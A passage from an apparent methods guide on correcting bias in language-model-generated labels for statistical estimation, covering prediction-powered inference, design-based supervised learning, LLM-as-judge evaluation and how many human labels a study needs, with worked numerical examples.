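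These figures treat the 5,000 comments as a sample from a larger platform. A researcher may instead want the share in only those 5,000, as Törnberg and Chueri wanted the share in their 13.8 million tweets. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) explains that the average model label then has no sampling error. If the researcher averages the model's labels over all 5,000 comments, the standard error of the prediction-powered estimate falls to 1.32 points, compared with 1.70 for the human-only estimate.

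### How much weight should the model's labels get?

Basic PPI can be less precise than ignoring the model. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by adding a weight, λ, that controls how much the model's labels count:

estimate = average reference label + λ × (average model label on the other items − average model label in the validation sample)

A weight of 0 gives the human-only estimate and a weight of 1 gives basic PPI. The difference in brackets averages zero over repeated samples, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. The researcher can therefore choose λ purely for precision. Writing R for the reference label and M for the model label, the variance is

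Var(R) / n + λ² × Var(M) × (1/n + 1/N) − 2λ × Cov(R, M) / n

This is a parabola in λ. Setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point:

λ* = Cov(R, M) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(M)]

On platform B, 18% of comments are both hostile and flagged, so the covariance is 0.18 − 0.20 × 0.26 = 0.128. The best weight is 0.128 / (1.111 × 0.1924), or about 0.60, and the standard error falls to 1.29 points. The researcher would need about 960 human labels to get the same precision without the model.

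The weight is below 1 because a flag is imperfect evidence. On platform B, 69% of flagged comments and 2.7% of unflagged ones are hostile, so an extra flag in the validation sample suggests about two-thirds of an extra hostile comment. Basic PPI adjusts as if it were a whole one. If the sample happened to contain the right number of hostile comments but ten extra false positives, basic PPI would give 18% and the tuned version 18.8%. (The best weight is slightly less than two-thirds because the average over the other 4,500 comments is uncertain too.)

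Basic PPI (a weight of 1) has a lower variance than human labels alone (a weight of 0) only if λ* is above one half, because the parabola is symmetrical around λ*. On Platform B, λ* is just above one half. The next table keeps 500 human labels and 4,500 model labels but changes the model's accuracy or the share of hostile comments. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Hostile share | Sensitivity and specificity | Human-only | Basic PPI | Best weight | Tuned PPI |
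|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.90 | 1.79 | 1.53 | 0.60 | 1.29 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.79 | 2.05 | 0.40 | 1.56 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.45 | 0.28 | 0.86 |

In the last row, the model is still 90% accurate, but the standard error of basic PPI is about 50% larger than that of the human-only estimate. This is because hostile comments are so rare that most of the comments the model flags are not hostile.

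At the best weight, the variance becomes

Var(R) / n × [1 − ρ² × N / (n + N)]

where ρ is the correlation between model and reference labels. The part in square brackets is never above 1, so the tuned estimate cannot be less precise than the human-only one if the researcher knows the best weight. The formula also limits how much the model can help. The correlation on platform B is 0.73, and even with unlimited model labels the standard error would fall only to 1.22 points. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this into a planning rule, in which the number of human labels a study needs falls by roughly ρ².

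The researcher has to estimate λ from the validation sample, which adds noise. This noise is negligible in large samples, but *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that it can outweigh the benefit of using the model in small ones. If the model's labels are unrelated to the human ones, the tuned estimate is always worse than human labels alone. If they are related, the model helps once the sample exceeds a minimum size. For normally distributed data, Song and colleagues show that the correlation must be above 1 / √(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. This threshold is about 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.04 with 500. Most useful models are well above 0.04, but a weak one may not reach 0.24.

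### Groups, medians and regressions

As with Rogan–Gladen, a researcher who compares groups has to correct each one separately. Corrections of −2 points for platform A and −6 points for platform B lower their shares from 22% and 26% to 20% each. If she instead pools equal numbers of human labels from the two platforms and calculates one correction, it will be about −4 points, the average of the two. The shares then fall to 18% and 22%, so the false gap of four points remains. Mozer proves that this bias equals the difference between the groups' average errors and that more human labels don't reduce it.

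Medians take more work because the model's average error is little help in correcting them. Suppose a model scores essays from 0 to 100 and the researcher wants to know whether the median human score could be 70. In the validation sample, human graders give 52% of essays a score of 70 or less and the model gives 47% such a score, so the correction is +5 points. The model gives 44% of the other essays a score of 70 or less, so the corrected share is 49%. If the confidence interval around 49% includes 50%, 70 belongs in the confidence interval for the median. The researcher repeats this test for every possible score.

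For a linear regression with the label as the outcome, PPI uses the formula for bias that Ludwig and colleagues set out:

corrected coefficient = coefficient from the model labels + coefficient from regressing (reference label − model label) on the same variables in the validation sample

Other regressions, such as logistic regression, have no such simple sum. Their coefficients are the ones that minimize a measure of misfit, called the loss, so PPI corrects the loss instead. The researcher calculates the loss using the model's labels on the other items, then adds the average change in loss when human labels replace the model's in the validation sample. She then chooses the coefficients that minimize this corrected loss.

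The original method had to test each possible combination of coefficients, which is impractical with more than two or three coefficients. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic showed how to find the minimum directly and calculate its standard error. They added the weight λ here too. Design-based supervised learning handles the same problem by building a corrected label for each item.

### When the predictor has seen the answers

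Some researchers train their own classifier on the human labels, then use the same labels to correct for its errors, which Song and colleagues call double-dipping. In the worst case, the classifier memorizes all 500 comments and makes no errors on them, so the correction is zero and the PPI estimate is the same as the uncorrected one. Song and colleagues tested double-dipping on housing data with prices predicted from satellite images. The confidence intervals were too narrow and missed the true value too often.

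Cross-fitting, which Zrnic and Candès adapted to PPI in 2024, solves the problem without requiring more labels. The researcher divides the 500 labelled comments into, say, ten groups of 50. She trains a classifier on nine groups, uses it to label the remaining group and the 4,500 other comments, and repeats this until each group has been left out once. For the 4,500 other comments, she averages the ten predictions. To calculate the correction, she compares each human label with the prediction from the classifier that wasn't trained on it.

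A researcher usually doesn't need cross-fitting if someone else trained the language model, but her prompt can cause a mild version of the same problem. If she rewrites the prompt until the model's labels match the 500 human labels, the model will probably make smaller errors on those comments than on the rest. She can avoid this by developing the prompt on a separate set of labelled comments.

### An older estimator with a new name

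Survey statisticians were using the PPI formula for averages decades ago. They often know something about everyone in a population, such as age and address from a register, but can interview only a few people. In 1976, Cassel, Särndal and Wretman proposed predicting everyone's answer from the register, averaging the predictions, and adding the average error among the people interviewed. They called this the difference estimator. Mozer shows that it is identical to basic PPI, and that tuned PPI is survey statisticians' "generalized regression estimator".

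PPI also has roots in the statistics of missing data. In 1994, James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Lue Ping Zhao studied regressions in which some values are missing, and their approach led to a family of estimators called augmented inverse probability weighting. To apply it here, the researcher treats the human labels that 4,500 comments lack as missing data. She adds up the predictions for all 5,000 comments. Then, for each of the 500 comments with a human label, she adds the prediction error (the human label minus the prediction) divided by the comment's chance of selection. That chance was one in ten, so each error counts ten times, once for its own comment and nine times for comments without human labels. Dividing the total by 5,000 gives the PPI estimate, except that the average prediction now covers all 5,000 comments instead of only the 4,500 without human labels.

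In this framework, the chance of selection can vary from item to item, and the best possible prediction is the expected reference label given everything the researcher knows about the item. Song and colleagues describe basic PPI as a special case in which the model's label serves as the prediction and every item has the same chance of selection. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025), a review of such methods, connects a more recent variant to work by Chen and Chen in 2000.

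For averages, PPI is an old estimator with a new name, and the original paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues calls its formula for the mean "the difference estimator". PPI is less clearly a renaming for medians and regressions, which survey statisticians mostly did not study. The missing-data literature did cover regressions, but its methods are hard to use without advanced training. PPI offered a single method for many kinds of estimate, along with free software, and it treats the model as a black box.

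Mozer argues that because these fields are separate, PPI users have neglected checks that are routine in surveys, such as comparing errors between groups. Researchers in each field are now using ideas from the other. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) applies PPI to opinion surveys and multiplies each respondent's prediction error by their survey weight, so the correction represents the population even if the sample over-represents some groups.

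### Checking a model judge

AI developers often want to know how frequently people prefer one chatbot's answers to another's. A model judge can compare thousands of pairs of answers, while people vote on a few. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) divides methods for correcting a judge's results into those that model its error rates, such as Rogan–Gladen, and those that don't, such as PPI.

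*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that basic PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, when the human labels are a random sample and the judge is imperfect but better than chance. Tuned PPI is even more precise, and for yes-or-no labels it matches the precision of maximum likelihood, which no method can beat without further information. On platform B, with the same 500 human labels, the standard error is 1.87 points for Rogan–Gladen, 1.53 for basic PPI and 1.29 for tuned PPI.

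The paper also tests the methods on Chatbot Arena votes from three match-ups between Claude Opus 4 and another model, each with 414 to 494 human votes. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges. The researchers kept a random 10% of the votes as the validation sample, hid the rest, and estimated the share of all votes that Claude had won. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits, using 90% intervals.

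| Method | Coverage (target: 90%) | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | From 0% to nearly 100%, depending on judge and match-up | Not compared |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 points |
| Basic PPI | Slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 points |
| Tuned PPI | Close to 90% | 27 to 30 points |

A Rogan–Gladen interval 76 points wide gives almost no information about who won. The judges were poor, with sensitivity and specificity adding up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is no better than chance. Rogan–Gladen divides by that sum minus 1, which was as small as 0.14.

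The comparison leaves out an estimate from the human votes alone. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 votes give a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the tuned PPI intervals. PPI corrected the judges' bias, but the judges' labels don't seem to have made the estimate any more precise than the votes alone would. This fits the warning in *No Free Lunch* about weak predictions and small samples.

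Rogan–Gladen still has an advantage when the mix of items in the validation sample differs from that in the full dataset. Suppose a researcher studying platform B deliberately gives her coders 250 hostile and 250 civil comments. The model misses 25 of the hostile comments and wrongly flags 25 of the civil ones, so the average error is zero and basic PPI leaves the estimate at 26%. Tuned PPI, with a weight of 0.60, gives about 36%. Only Rogan–Gladen gives the correct figure of 20%. PPI can handle such a sample only if the researcher knows each comment's chance of selection and weights the errors accordingly.

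### Which automatic scores save the most human work?

Since PPI removes the bias, a developer choosing a judge should care about how much human labelling it saves. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) measured this for machine translation. It used six datasets from an annual translation competition, each with 11 to 17 translation systems and 25 to 35 automatic metrics. A metric is any program that scores a translation, from simple word matching to a language model acting as judge.

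Without human labels, GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, gave very narrow 95% intervals for the difference between two systems, but these intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Adding a PPI correction with 20 to 200 human-scored inputs brought coverage close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from the human scores alone.

To rank the metrics, the team compared translation systems in pairs. For each input, they calculated how much better people rated one system's translation than the other's. They did the same with the metric's scores and squared the correlation between the two sets of differences. They averaged this over all pairs of systems and called the result the prediction-powered saving ratio. A ratio of 0.4 means a developer could reach the same precision with about 40% fewer human-scored inputs.

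The ratio is based on differences because a metric can do well overall just by detecting which sentences are hard to translate, which doesn't help decide which system translated a given sentence better. MetricX, a metric trained to predict translation quality, narrowed the intervals much more than BLEU, an older metric that counts matching words. The resulting rankings of metrics differed substantially from those produced by the usual system-level measures, which check whether a metric puts whole systems in the same order as people do. A metric that consistently gives worse translations higher scores can still have a high ratio, because PPI can give it a negative weight.

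The team also found that developers should have people score both systems on the same inputs, because using different inputs raised the variance of the PPI estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. With few human scores, the standard PPI test could produce too many false findings, so the team developed a permutation test for small samples. It randomly flips the signs of the differences to estimate how large a gap could arise by chance.

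### Using several judges, or dropping bad predictions

*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) combines judges with different prices. For example, a developer could have a cheap judge score every answer, an expensive judge score some of them, and people score a few. The expensive judge's scores are used to correct the cheap judge's average, and the human scores to correct the expensive judge's. The method calculates how many scores to buy from each combination of judges within a fixed budget. It relies mostly on cheap judges when the budget is small and adds expensive ones as the budget grows. In three sets of experiments on grading language models, it gave smaller errors than existing methods at the same cost.

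*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) proposes discarding predictions where they are uninformative. In its example, the predictions rise with the true values in the upper half of the data, but in the lower half they fall as the true values rise. The overall correlation is zero, so the best single weight is zero and tuned PPI gains nothing. Using the predictions only in the upper half cuts the variance by up to 16%. The estimate stays unbiased because the same filter applies to the validation sample and the other items. With real data, the researcher has to learn from her human labels where the predictions are informative, which is harder when she has few labels. She can also make better use of those labels by choosing which items people check, instead of picking them all with equal probability.

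## How are regressions corrected?

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects a regression's coefficients or its loss. Design-based supervised learning (DSL) corrects the labels first, then runs the regression on them. It gives every item a corrected label:

corrected label = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Y is the reference label. R is 1 if people labelled the item and 0 if they did not. (The symbols here follow the original DSL paper, whereas the PPI formulas used R for the reference label.) π is the sampling probability, the known chance that people would label the item. g is a prediction of Y, based on the model label and anything else the researcher knows about the item. When R is 0, the second term disappears, so the formula works for items without a reference label.

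The researcher takes four steps, starting with cross-fitting as in PPI:

1. She splits all the items at random into groups. Egami and colleagues used five.
2. For each group, she fits a prediction of Y using only the human-labelled items in the other groups. This can be a simple regression or a more flexible method, such as a random forest.
3. She uses that prediction to calculate the corrected label of every item in the group.
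4. She runs her regression on the corrected labels of all the items.

On platform B, the researcher has 5,000 comments and human labels for a random 500, so π is 0.1. If g depends only on whether the model flagged the comment, it is 0.69 for flagged comments and 0.027 for unflagged ones, since those are the proportions that are hostile.

| Comment | Corrected label | Number in a typical sample |
|---|---|---|
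| Flagged, no human label | 0.69 | 1,170 |
| Unflagged, no human label | 0.03 | 3,330 |
| Flagged, human label hostile | 3.77 | 90 |
| Flagged, human label civil | −6.23 | 40 |
| Unflagged, human label hostile | 9.76 | 10 |
| Unflagged, human label civil | −0.24 | 360 |

The corrected labels add up to 1,000, or 20% of the 5,000 comments, which matches the true share. A civil comment can get a label as absurd-looking as −6.23 because people check only one comment in ten, so the correction subtracts each checked comment's error ten times. This comment's prediction is 0.69 too high, so its label is 0.69 − 10 × 0.69.

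### Why it works

Take one item and imagine drawing the validation sample again and again. Y stays the same, and g does not depend on whether people labelled this item, because the researcher fitted it on other groups. Only R changes, and its average is π. Therefore

average corrected label = g + (π / π) × (Y − g) = Y

The flagged civil comment gets 0.69 in nine draws out of ten and −6.23 in the tenth, which averages to 0. A coefficient in a linear regression is a weighted sum of the labels, with weights that depend only on the explanatory variables, so the coefficient is right on average if each label is. The same argument applies to the equations that define the coefficients in logistic regression, and the estimate approaches the target as the sample grows.

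The researcher must not round the corrected labels or force them into the range from 0 to 1, because that would bring back the bias. If she changed −6.23 to 0, for example, the comment's average would be 0.62. The extreme values also keep the standard errors accurate, because they reflect how many comments each human label represents. For the hostile share on platform B, the spread of the corrected labels gives a standard error of 1.29 points, the same as tuned PPI. In this simple case the fitted prediction serves the same purpose as PPI's weight, because it counts a flag as about two-thirds of a hostile comment.

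The proof makes no assumption about the quality of g. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review for economists, stress that the researcher learns about the errors from the way she chose the validation sample, so she needs no theory of how the model produces its labels. She does need to know π, which must be above zero for every item. Carlson and Dell (2025), in *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data*, point out that social scientists often violate this condition by checking only documents that contain certain keywords and then analyzing the whole collection. The human labels then can't reveal errors in the documents without those keywords. An annotator who skips texts that are hard to judge causes a similar problem, because the chance of getting a human label then depends on the text in a way nobody recorded.

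Using g alone as the label can bias the regression. Suppose the researcher compares platforms A and B and fits one prediction for both, based only on the flag. The average prediction is 18.6% on A and 21.4% on B, so a false gap of 2.9 points remains. The second term of the corrected label removes this gap, because the regression averages the prediction errors separately on each platform. She could also include the platform as an input to the prediction, which would reduce the noise.

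### The 2023 experiments

Egami and colleagues tested DSL with models that are now long out of date, but their experiments are still useful for judging the method. In the first, they took 10,000 congressional bills that trained coders had sorted by topic. GPT-3 labelled whether each bill concerned the macroeconomy. They then ran a logistic regression of that label on whether the sponsor was a senator, whether the sponsor was a Democrat, and the sponsor's ideology score.

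GPT-3 was 68% accurate when half the bills were about the macroeconomy and 90% accurate when a tenth were, though it could have scored 90% in the second case by never choosing that topic. Over 500 repetitions, only DSL and the human-only estimate had little bias and coverage near 95%. In the balanced case, DSL's root mean squared error (the typical distance between the estimate and the target) was 14% lower than that of the human-only estimate, and 31% lower when the prompt included five worked examples.

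The second experiment used 17 text tasks and flan-ul2, an open model from Google. The team used about 500 texts, 100 of them with human labels, to estimate how common each category was. The table shows four of the tasks.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Uncorrected bias | Uncorrected coverage | DSL coverage | Total error, human-only | Total error, DSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.0 points | 0.6% | 96.2% | 5.0 | 4.3 |
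| Emotion | 70% | 2.0 points | 67.2% | 94.0% | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.8 points | 0% | 94.8% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 36% | 9.8 points | 17.4% | 94.1% | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Other researchers had suggested that 70% accuracy might be enough for some analyses of totals. The model passed that threshold on the misinformation task, yet the uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true share. DSL corrected the coverage on every task, but it could gain little from uninformative labels. For misinformation and emotion, adding the model's labels helped about as much as collecting a third more human labels, while for toxicity and hate speech it helped almost not at all.

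### When the label explains something else

The 2023 method covered only labels used as the outcome. In 2024 the same team published a general framework for predicted variables, and *LLMs for Social Science*, a set of teaching slides, notes that DSL also works when the labels are the explanatory variables. The researcher can't simply put the corrected labels into the regression, though. With one explanatory variable, the coefficient is

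[average of (label × outcome) − average label × average outcome] / [average of label² − (average label)²]

On platform B, hostile comments get 15 replies and civil ones get 5. The average of label × replies is 3, the average label is 0.2 and the average number of replies is 7, so the numerator of the regression slope is 3 − 0.2 × 7 = 1.6. The corrected labels give the correct value for each of these quantities on average.

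The corrected labels fail in the denominator because it squares them. The civil comment with a corrected label of −6.23 adds 39 to the sum of squares when it should add 0. The average squared label comes out at 0.87 instead of 0.20, and the denominator at 0.83 instead of 0.16. As a result, the estimated effect of hostility is 1.9 replies, when the true effect is 10. Even the uncorrected labels gave a closer estimate of 6.7.

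Carlson and Dell solve this by correcting the square separately:

corrected square = g₂ + (R / π) × (Y² − g₂)

where g₂ is a prediction of the squared label. For a yes-or-no label this is easy, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. The square of the label is the label, so the researcher can use the ordinary corrected label in its place. The bottom line becomes 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16, and the effect is 1.6 / 0.16 = 10.

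For scores, the square needs a separate prediction. If an essay is equally likely to score 0 or 100, the best prediction of its score is 50. The square of 50 is 2,500, but the best prediction of the squared score is 5,000, the average of 0² and 100². A researcher who squares her prediction still gets a valid answer, because the human labels correct the difference, but her intervals will usually be wider.

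With more explanatory variables, the equations also contain the label multiplied by each of them, and the ordinary corrected label is enough to correct those products. Carlson and Dell's general rule is to replace each function of the missing label in the equations with a corrected version of that function. The rule covers instrumental variables, differences between groups and several other common analyses.

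This method also handles errors that are related to the outcome. In the earlier example, the wrongly flagged comments were on heated topics and averaged 20 replies, and calibration raised the estimate to 19.4. The corrected equations still give 10 because the human-labelled comments show how the errors vary with replies.

The researcher may even use the number of replies to predict hostility. If she ran her regression on the predictions alone, she would be partly using the number of replies to explain itself. After correction, using replies in the predictions is harmless and can make the estimate more precise, because the number of replies a comment gets is evidence about whether it was hostile.

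### Correcting the equation or the coefficient

Researchers can avoid working out a correction for each product and square. *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates* introduced a method called AI-PI, which corrects the whole estimating equation. A linear regression chooses its coefficients so that, on average, each explanatory variable multiplied by the regression's remaining error is zero. AI-PI calculates that average for any candidate coefficients as

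average with human labels + λ × (average with model labels, all items − average with model labels, validation sample)

It then solves for the coefficients that make the result zero. The averages over the validation sample weight each item by 1/π. The formula resembles tuned PPI, and the bracket again averages zero for any weight λ. Here, though, the model label can appear anywhere in the equation. AI-PI can also combine several models and prompts, each with its own weight. If all the models and prompts are poor, their weights shrink towards zero, which leaves the human-only estimate.

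The width of the corrected intervals depends heavily on how the models are weighted. In simulations with 5,000 items and three models, people labelled 5% of the items. Uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true coefficient. When the three models' weights were equal and added up to one, the corrected intervals were about three times as wide as those from human labels alone. When the data were used to choose both the weights and the items for people to label, the corrected intervals were about 30% narrower than those from human labels alone in two of the three set-ups, with coverage near 95%. In the third set-up, the models were accurate on typical items but very inaccurate on extreme ones, and coverage was 87.6% because the method had only 125 pilot labels for estimating where the models failed.

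The paper then applies AI-PI to news headlines and stock returns from 2009 to 2020. Four OpenAI models with three prompts each gave 12 uncorrected estimates of how strongly good news predicts the next month's return.

| Estimate | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, 12 combinations | 0.083 to 0.226 | Varies |
| Human labels only (5% of the data) | 0.561 | −0.027 to 1.149 |
| AI-PI | 0.312 | 0.010 to 0.614 |

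AI-PI produced an interval half as wide as the one from human labels alone. Its estimate is higher than all 12 uncorrected estimates, as one would expect if labelling errors had shrunk them. But its interval contains all 12, so the regression alone does not prove that they were too low. Better evidence comes from the headlines with human labels, on which the models were 75% to 86% accurate and made some large errors.

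*Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025), by Kluger and colleagues, makes the correction at the last possible moment, on the finished coefficients. The method is called predict-then-debias. The researcher runs her usual regression three times and combines the results:

estimate = human-label coefficient, validation sample + Ω × (model-label coefficient, other items − model-label coefficient, validation sample)

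Ω is a weight, or a matrix of weights if there are several coefficients. Suppose the human labels in the validation sample give an effect of 11 replies, the model labels on the same comments give 7.4, and the model labels on the other comments give 6.7. The model-label estimate is higher in the validation sample than in the other comments, so the validation sample seems to overstate the effect a little. With a weight of 1, the corrected estimate is 11 + (6.7 − 7.4) = 10.3.

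This method needs no new equations, so it suits analyses whose software the researcher can't easily change. She can use a bootstrap to get the confidence interval. She redraws the human-labelled items and the other items separately, runs the three regressions again, and repeats this many times. If she sampled some kinds of item more heavily than others, she redraws within each kind.

### Labels averaged over people, places or years

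Often a regression compares groups of texts, such as forums, rather than individual texts. A researcher might label comments to find out whether forums with more hostility lose more members. The explanatory variable is each forum's share of hostile comments, and an annotator would have to read the whole forum to check it. The methods above don't apply directly, because they need a reference value for the variable in the regression.

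Carlson and Dell proceed in two stages. The researcher first estimates each forum's share with corrected labels. This removes the systematic error but leaves random noise, whose size she can calculate. In the second stage she deals with that noise, which would otherwise shrink the coefficient, as it did in the monthly index of economic uncertainty that Battaglia and colleagues studied. With one explanatory variable,

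coefficient = covariance of corrected share and outcome / (variance of corrected share − average squared standard error)

Suppose the true shares have a standard deviation of five percentage points across forums, and each corrected share has a standard error of three points. The variance of the corrected shares is then 25 + 9 = 34, so an ordinary regression would estimate only 25/34, or 74%, of the true effect. Subtracting the 9 from that variance before estimating the effect corrects this.

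The human labels can become expensive. With platform B's error rates and human labels for a tenth of the comments, a standard error of three points takes about 93 human labels per forum, or more than 4,600 for fifty forums. The researcher could pool the labels across forums only by assuming that the model's errors are similar in all of them, which is the assumption she was trying to avoid. With too few labels per forum, the noise can be as large as the real variation, and the denominator of the formula gets close to zero.

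This second stage is unnecessary when the average is the outcome, as in a study of which forums become hostile, because random noise in the outcome of a linear regression widens the confidence intervals but does not bias the coefficients.

Carlson and Dell applied the method to the yearly version of the uncertainty index from 1985 to 2010. They used half the original human labels to train a classifier and the other half to correct it. They tried a keyword rule (65% accurate) and a small neural network (82% accurate). The uncorrected indices were modestly too low in many years, and the correction made their confidence intervals much wider. The neural network's corrected index had narrower intervals than the keyword rule's.

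They then related firms' employment growth to changes in the index, scaled by each firm's exposure to government policy. A change from one year to the next contains the noise of both years, so they had to subtract both. When they ran an ordinary regression on the corrected index and ignored the noise, the estimate shrank, as the theory predicts. The uncorrected index gave an estimate close to the fully corrected one, but only by luck, because its systematic error and its noise biased the coefficient in opposite directions. The confidence interval around that uncorrected estimate was also too narrow.

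### DSL or PPI?

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four text datasets of product reviews, misinformation, short biographies and offensive German tweets. Four models, including DeepSeek v3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, labelled the texts. The researchers ran logistic regressions with the label as the outcome and four explanatory variables, such as text length. They measured how far each estimate was from the one based on expert labels for every text, and repeated each test 250 times.

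Averaged over datasets and models, PPI had a lower total error than the human-only estimate at every sample size. DSL's error was lower still at almost every size, which makes sense if its fitted prediction extracted more information from the same human labels. Both methods also improved as the team added texts with only model labels.

But DSL was less dependable. On the misinformation dataset, its error was higher than both PPI's and the human-only estimate's, regardless of the number of expert labels. The team ruled out problems in preparing the data and failures of the fitting software to converge. Agreement between the model and the experts did not predict DSL's poor performance either. The team suggests that dividing by sampling probabilities may make DSL unstable, but the cause is unknown.

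DSL also did worse than the human-only estimate when experts had labelled nearly all the texts. This is odd, because when π is 1 the corrected label equals the reference label and the error should vanish. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels, so the benchmark doesn't show how they compare in very small studies. The benchmark tested only outcomes, and it measured total error instead of coverage. A researcher who uses DSL should compare its standard error with the human-only one, since a larger standard error from DSL suggests that the model's labels are not helping.

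### Keeping the model's probabilities

Most researchers ask a model for one category per text, but they could ask how likely each category is. For a news sentence, the model might assign 70% to factual, 20% to mixed and 10% to opinion, whereas the usual label would be only "factual". In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li tested whether the extra information helps.

Wang and Li used GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic and the open model Qwen3-32B, all with reasoning switched off. The models labelled 3,575 news sentences as factual, mixed or opinion, 2,974 online comments for hate speech, and 4,271 protest events by type. They then ran regressions relating the categories to the outlet's political leaning, the platform, or the year and region. All the items had human labels, but Wang and Li used only a small random sample of those labels to correct each regression, and repeated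 this 2,000 times. Each comparison used the same model answer twice, once as probabilities and once as the single most likely category.

Three models and three datasets gave nine comparisons. Without correction, probabilities had the lower total error in five of them, little better than chance. With either a PPI-style correction or DSL, they had the lower total error in all nine. They cut the error by 3% to 21% with the PPI-style correction and by 0.6% to 4% with DSL.

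The gain was probably larger for PPI because this version used the model's output at full weight. If a label is wrong, a probability of 0.7 overstates it less than a 1 does. DSL already learns from the human labels how much weight to give the model's chosen category, so probabilities can help it only if they add new information. A simulation by Wang and Li supports this. With made-up probabilities that were always 70% for the chosen category and 15% for each of the other two, DSL gained nothing, but the PPI-style estimate still improved.

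The real probabilities contained new information. Among the news sentences that a model labelled factual, human annotators agreed more often when the model gave a higher probability. The same was true of sentences labelled opinion, but not of those labelled mixed. The benefit also depended on the model. On the hate speech task, Luna gave its chosen category a probability of at least 95% for 88% of the comments, so its probabilities were hardly different from single labels. Sonnet 5 did so for only 6% of the comments, and using its probabilities helped more. With DSL, using probabilities reduced the number of human labels needed by about 6% to 12% on the news and protest tasks, and the probabilities cost nothing extra to collect.

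### When correction increases the error

The study also has a result that seems to be evidence against correction. The table shows total error in percentage points when the models gave probabilities, with 500 human judgments for news (five on each of 100 sentences), 300 comments for hate speech and 450 events for protests.

| Task and model | Uncorrected | PPI-style | DSL | Human-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
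| News, Qwen3-32B | 16.80 | 9.82 | 11.30 | 12.35 |
| Hate speech, GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.62 | 5.78 | 4.81 | 5.23 |
| Hate speech, Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.16 | 4.84 | 4.66 | 5.23 |
| Hate speech, Qwen3-32B | 3.84 | 5.62 | 4.78 | 5.23 |
| Protests, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.80 | 4.40 | 4.12 | 5.19 |
| Protests, Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.46 | 4.38 | 4.09 | 5.19 |
| Protests, Qwen3-32B | 4.06 | 4.53 | 4.30 | 5.19 |

In five of these seven rows, the uncorrected estimate was closer to the truth than either corrected one. The reason is that total error has two parts:

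total error² = bias² + variance

The uncorrected estimates used every item, and the collection was the same in each repetition, so they had no variance and all their error was bias. DSL had almost no bias (at most 0.65 points on any coefficient), but its estimates varied with which few hundred items people had labelled. When the model's bias is small and human labels are scarce, the correction can add more error through variance than it removes by reducing bias.

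With more human labels, DSL's error falls below the uncorrected error, because the extra labels reduce DSL's error but leave the uncorrected bias unchanged. For hate speech with Luna, DSL's error fell from 4.81 points with 300 labelled comments to 3.81 with 450, compared with 4.62 uncorrected. The change was larger in one simulation, where DSL with human labels for 50 items cut the largest bias from 10.2 points to 0.4 but raised the total error from 7.0 to 11.4. With 250 items, its total error was 5.0.

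A researcher can't use this table to decide when to skip the correction. Wang and Li could compare the errors only because they had human labels for every item. Someone with only Qwen's labels could not have known that her error was about 4 points on the protests and 17 on the news sentences, and she would have had no valid interval.

DSL's intervals reflected its errors, with average coverage between 93.3% and 95.3% in all nine comparisons. Using probabilities narrowed the intervals without reducing coverage much. Coverage was lower for some individual coefficients, and the lowest in the protest data with Sonnet 5 was about 91%. Rare categories may be part of the reason. Only 97 of the 4,271 events were demonstrations, so a sample of 450 contains about ten, too few to estimate either the correction or its uncertainty reliably.

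## How many human labels are needed?

The number of human labels needed depends on whether the researcher wants to measure the model's error, correct an estimate or detect a difference between groups. On platform B, a few hundred are enough for a useful correction, but proving that an estimate needs no correction can require labelling more comments than she has.

The precision of an estimate depends mainly on how many items people label, and much less on what share of the collection they label. Some guides still give the number as a percentage. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, for example, says that expert labels for 5–10% of a collection are typically enough to correct an estimate. But 5% of 1,000 clinical notes is only 50 notes, while 5% of Törnberg and Chueri's 13.8 million tweets is 690,000, far more than a study could afford or use.

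### Measuring the model's error

On platform B, the model overstates the hostile share by six percentage points. To estimate an average error like this one to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the researcher needs about

human labels = 1.96² × variance of the errors / d²

The variance of the errors on platform B is 0.0964, so a margin of two points takes 3.84 × 0.0964 / 0.02², or about 930 labels. To compare the platforms, she needs to estimate the gap between their average errors. The variance on platform A is 0.0596, and the two variances add, so a margin of two points on the gap takes about 1,500 labels per platform.

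Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, so it takes a very large number to show that a model is good enough to use without correction. With 5,000 comments per platform, the largest tolerable false gap was about 0.4 points, as calculated earlier. Narrowing the margin from two points to 0.4, a fifth of the width, would take 25 times as many labels, about 37,500 per platform. She has only 5,000 comments from each, and if people labelled all of them, she would not need the model.

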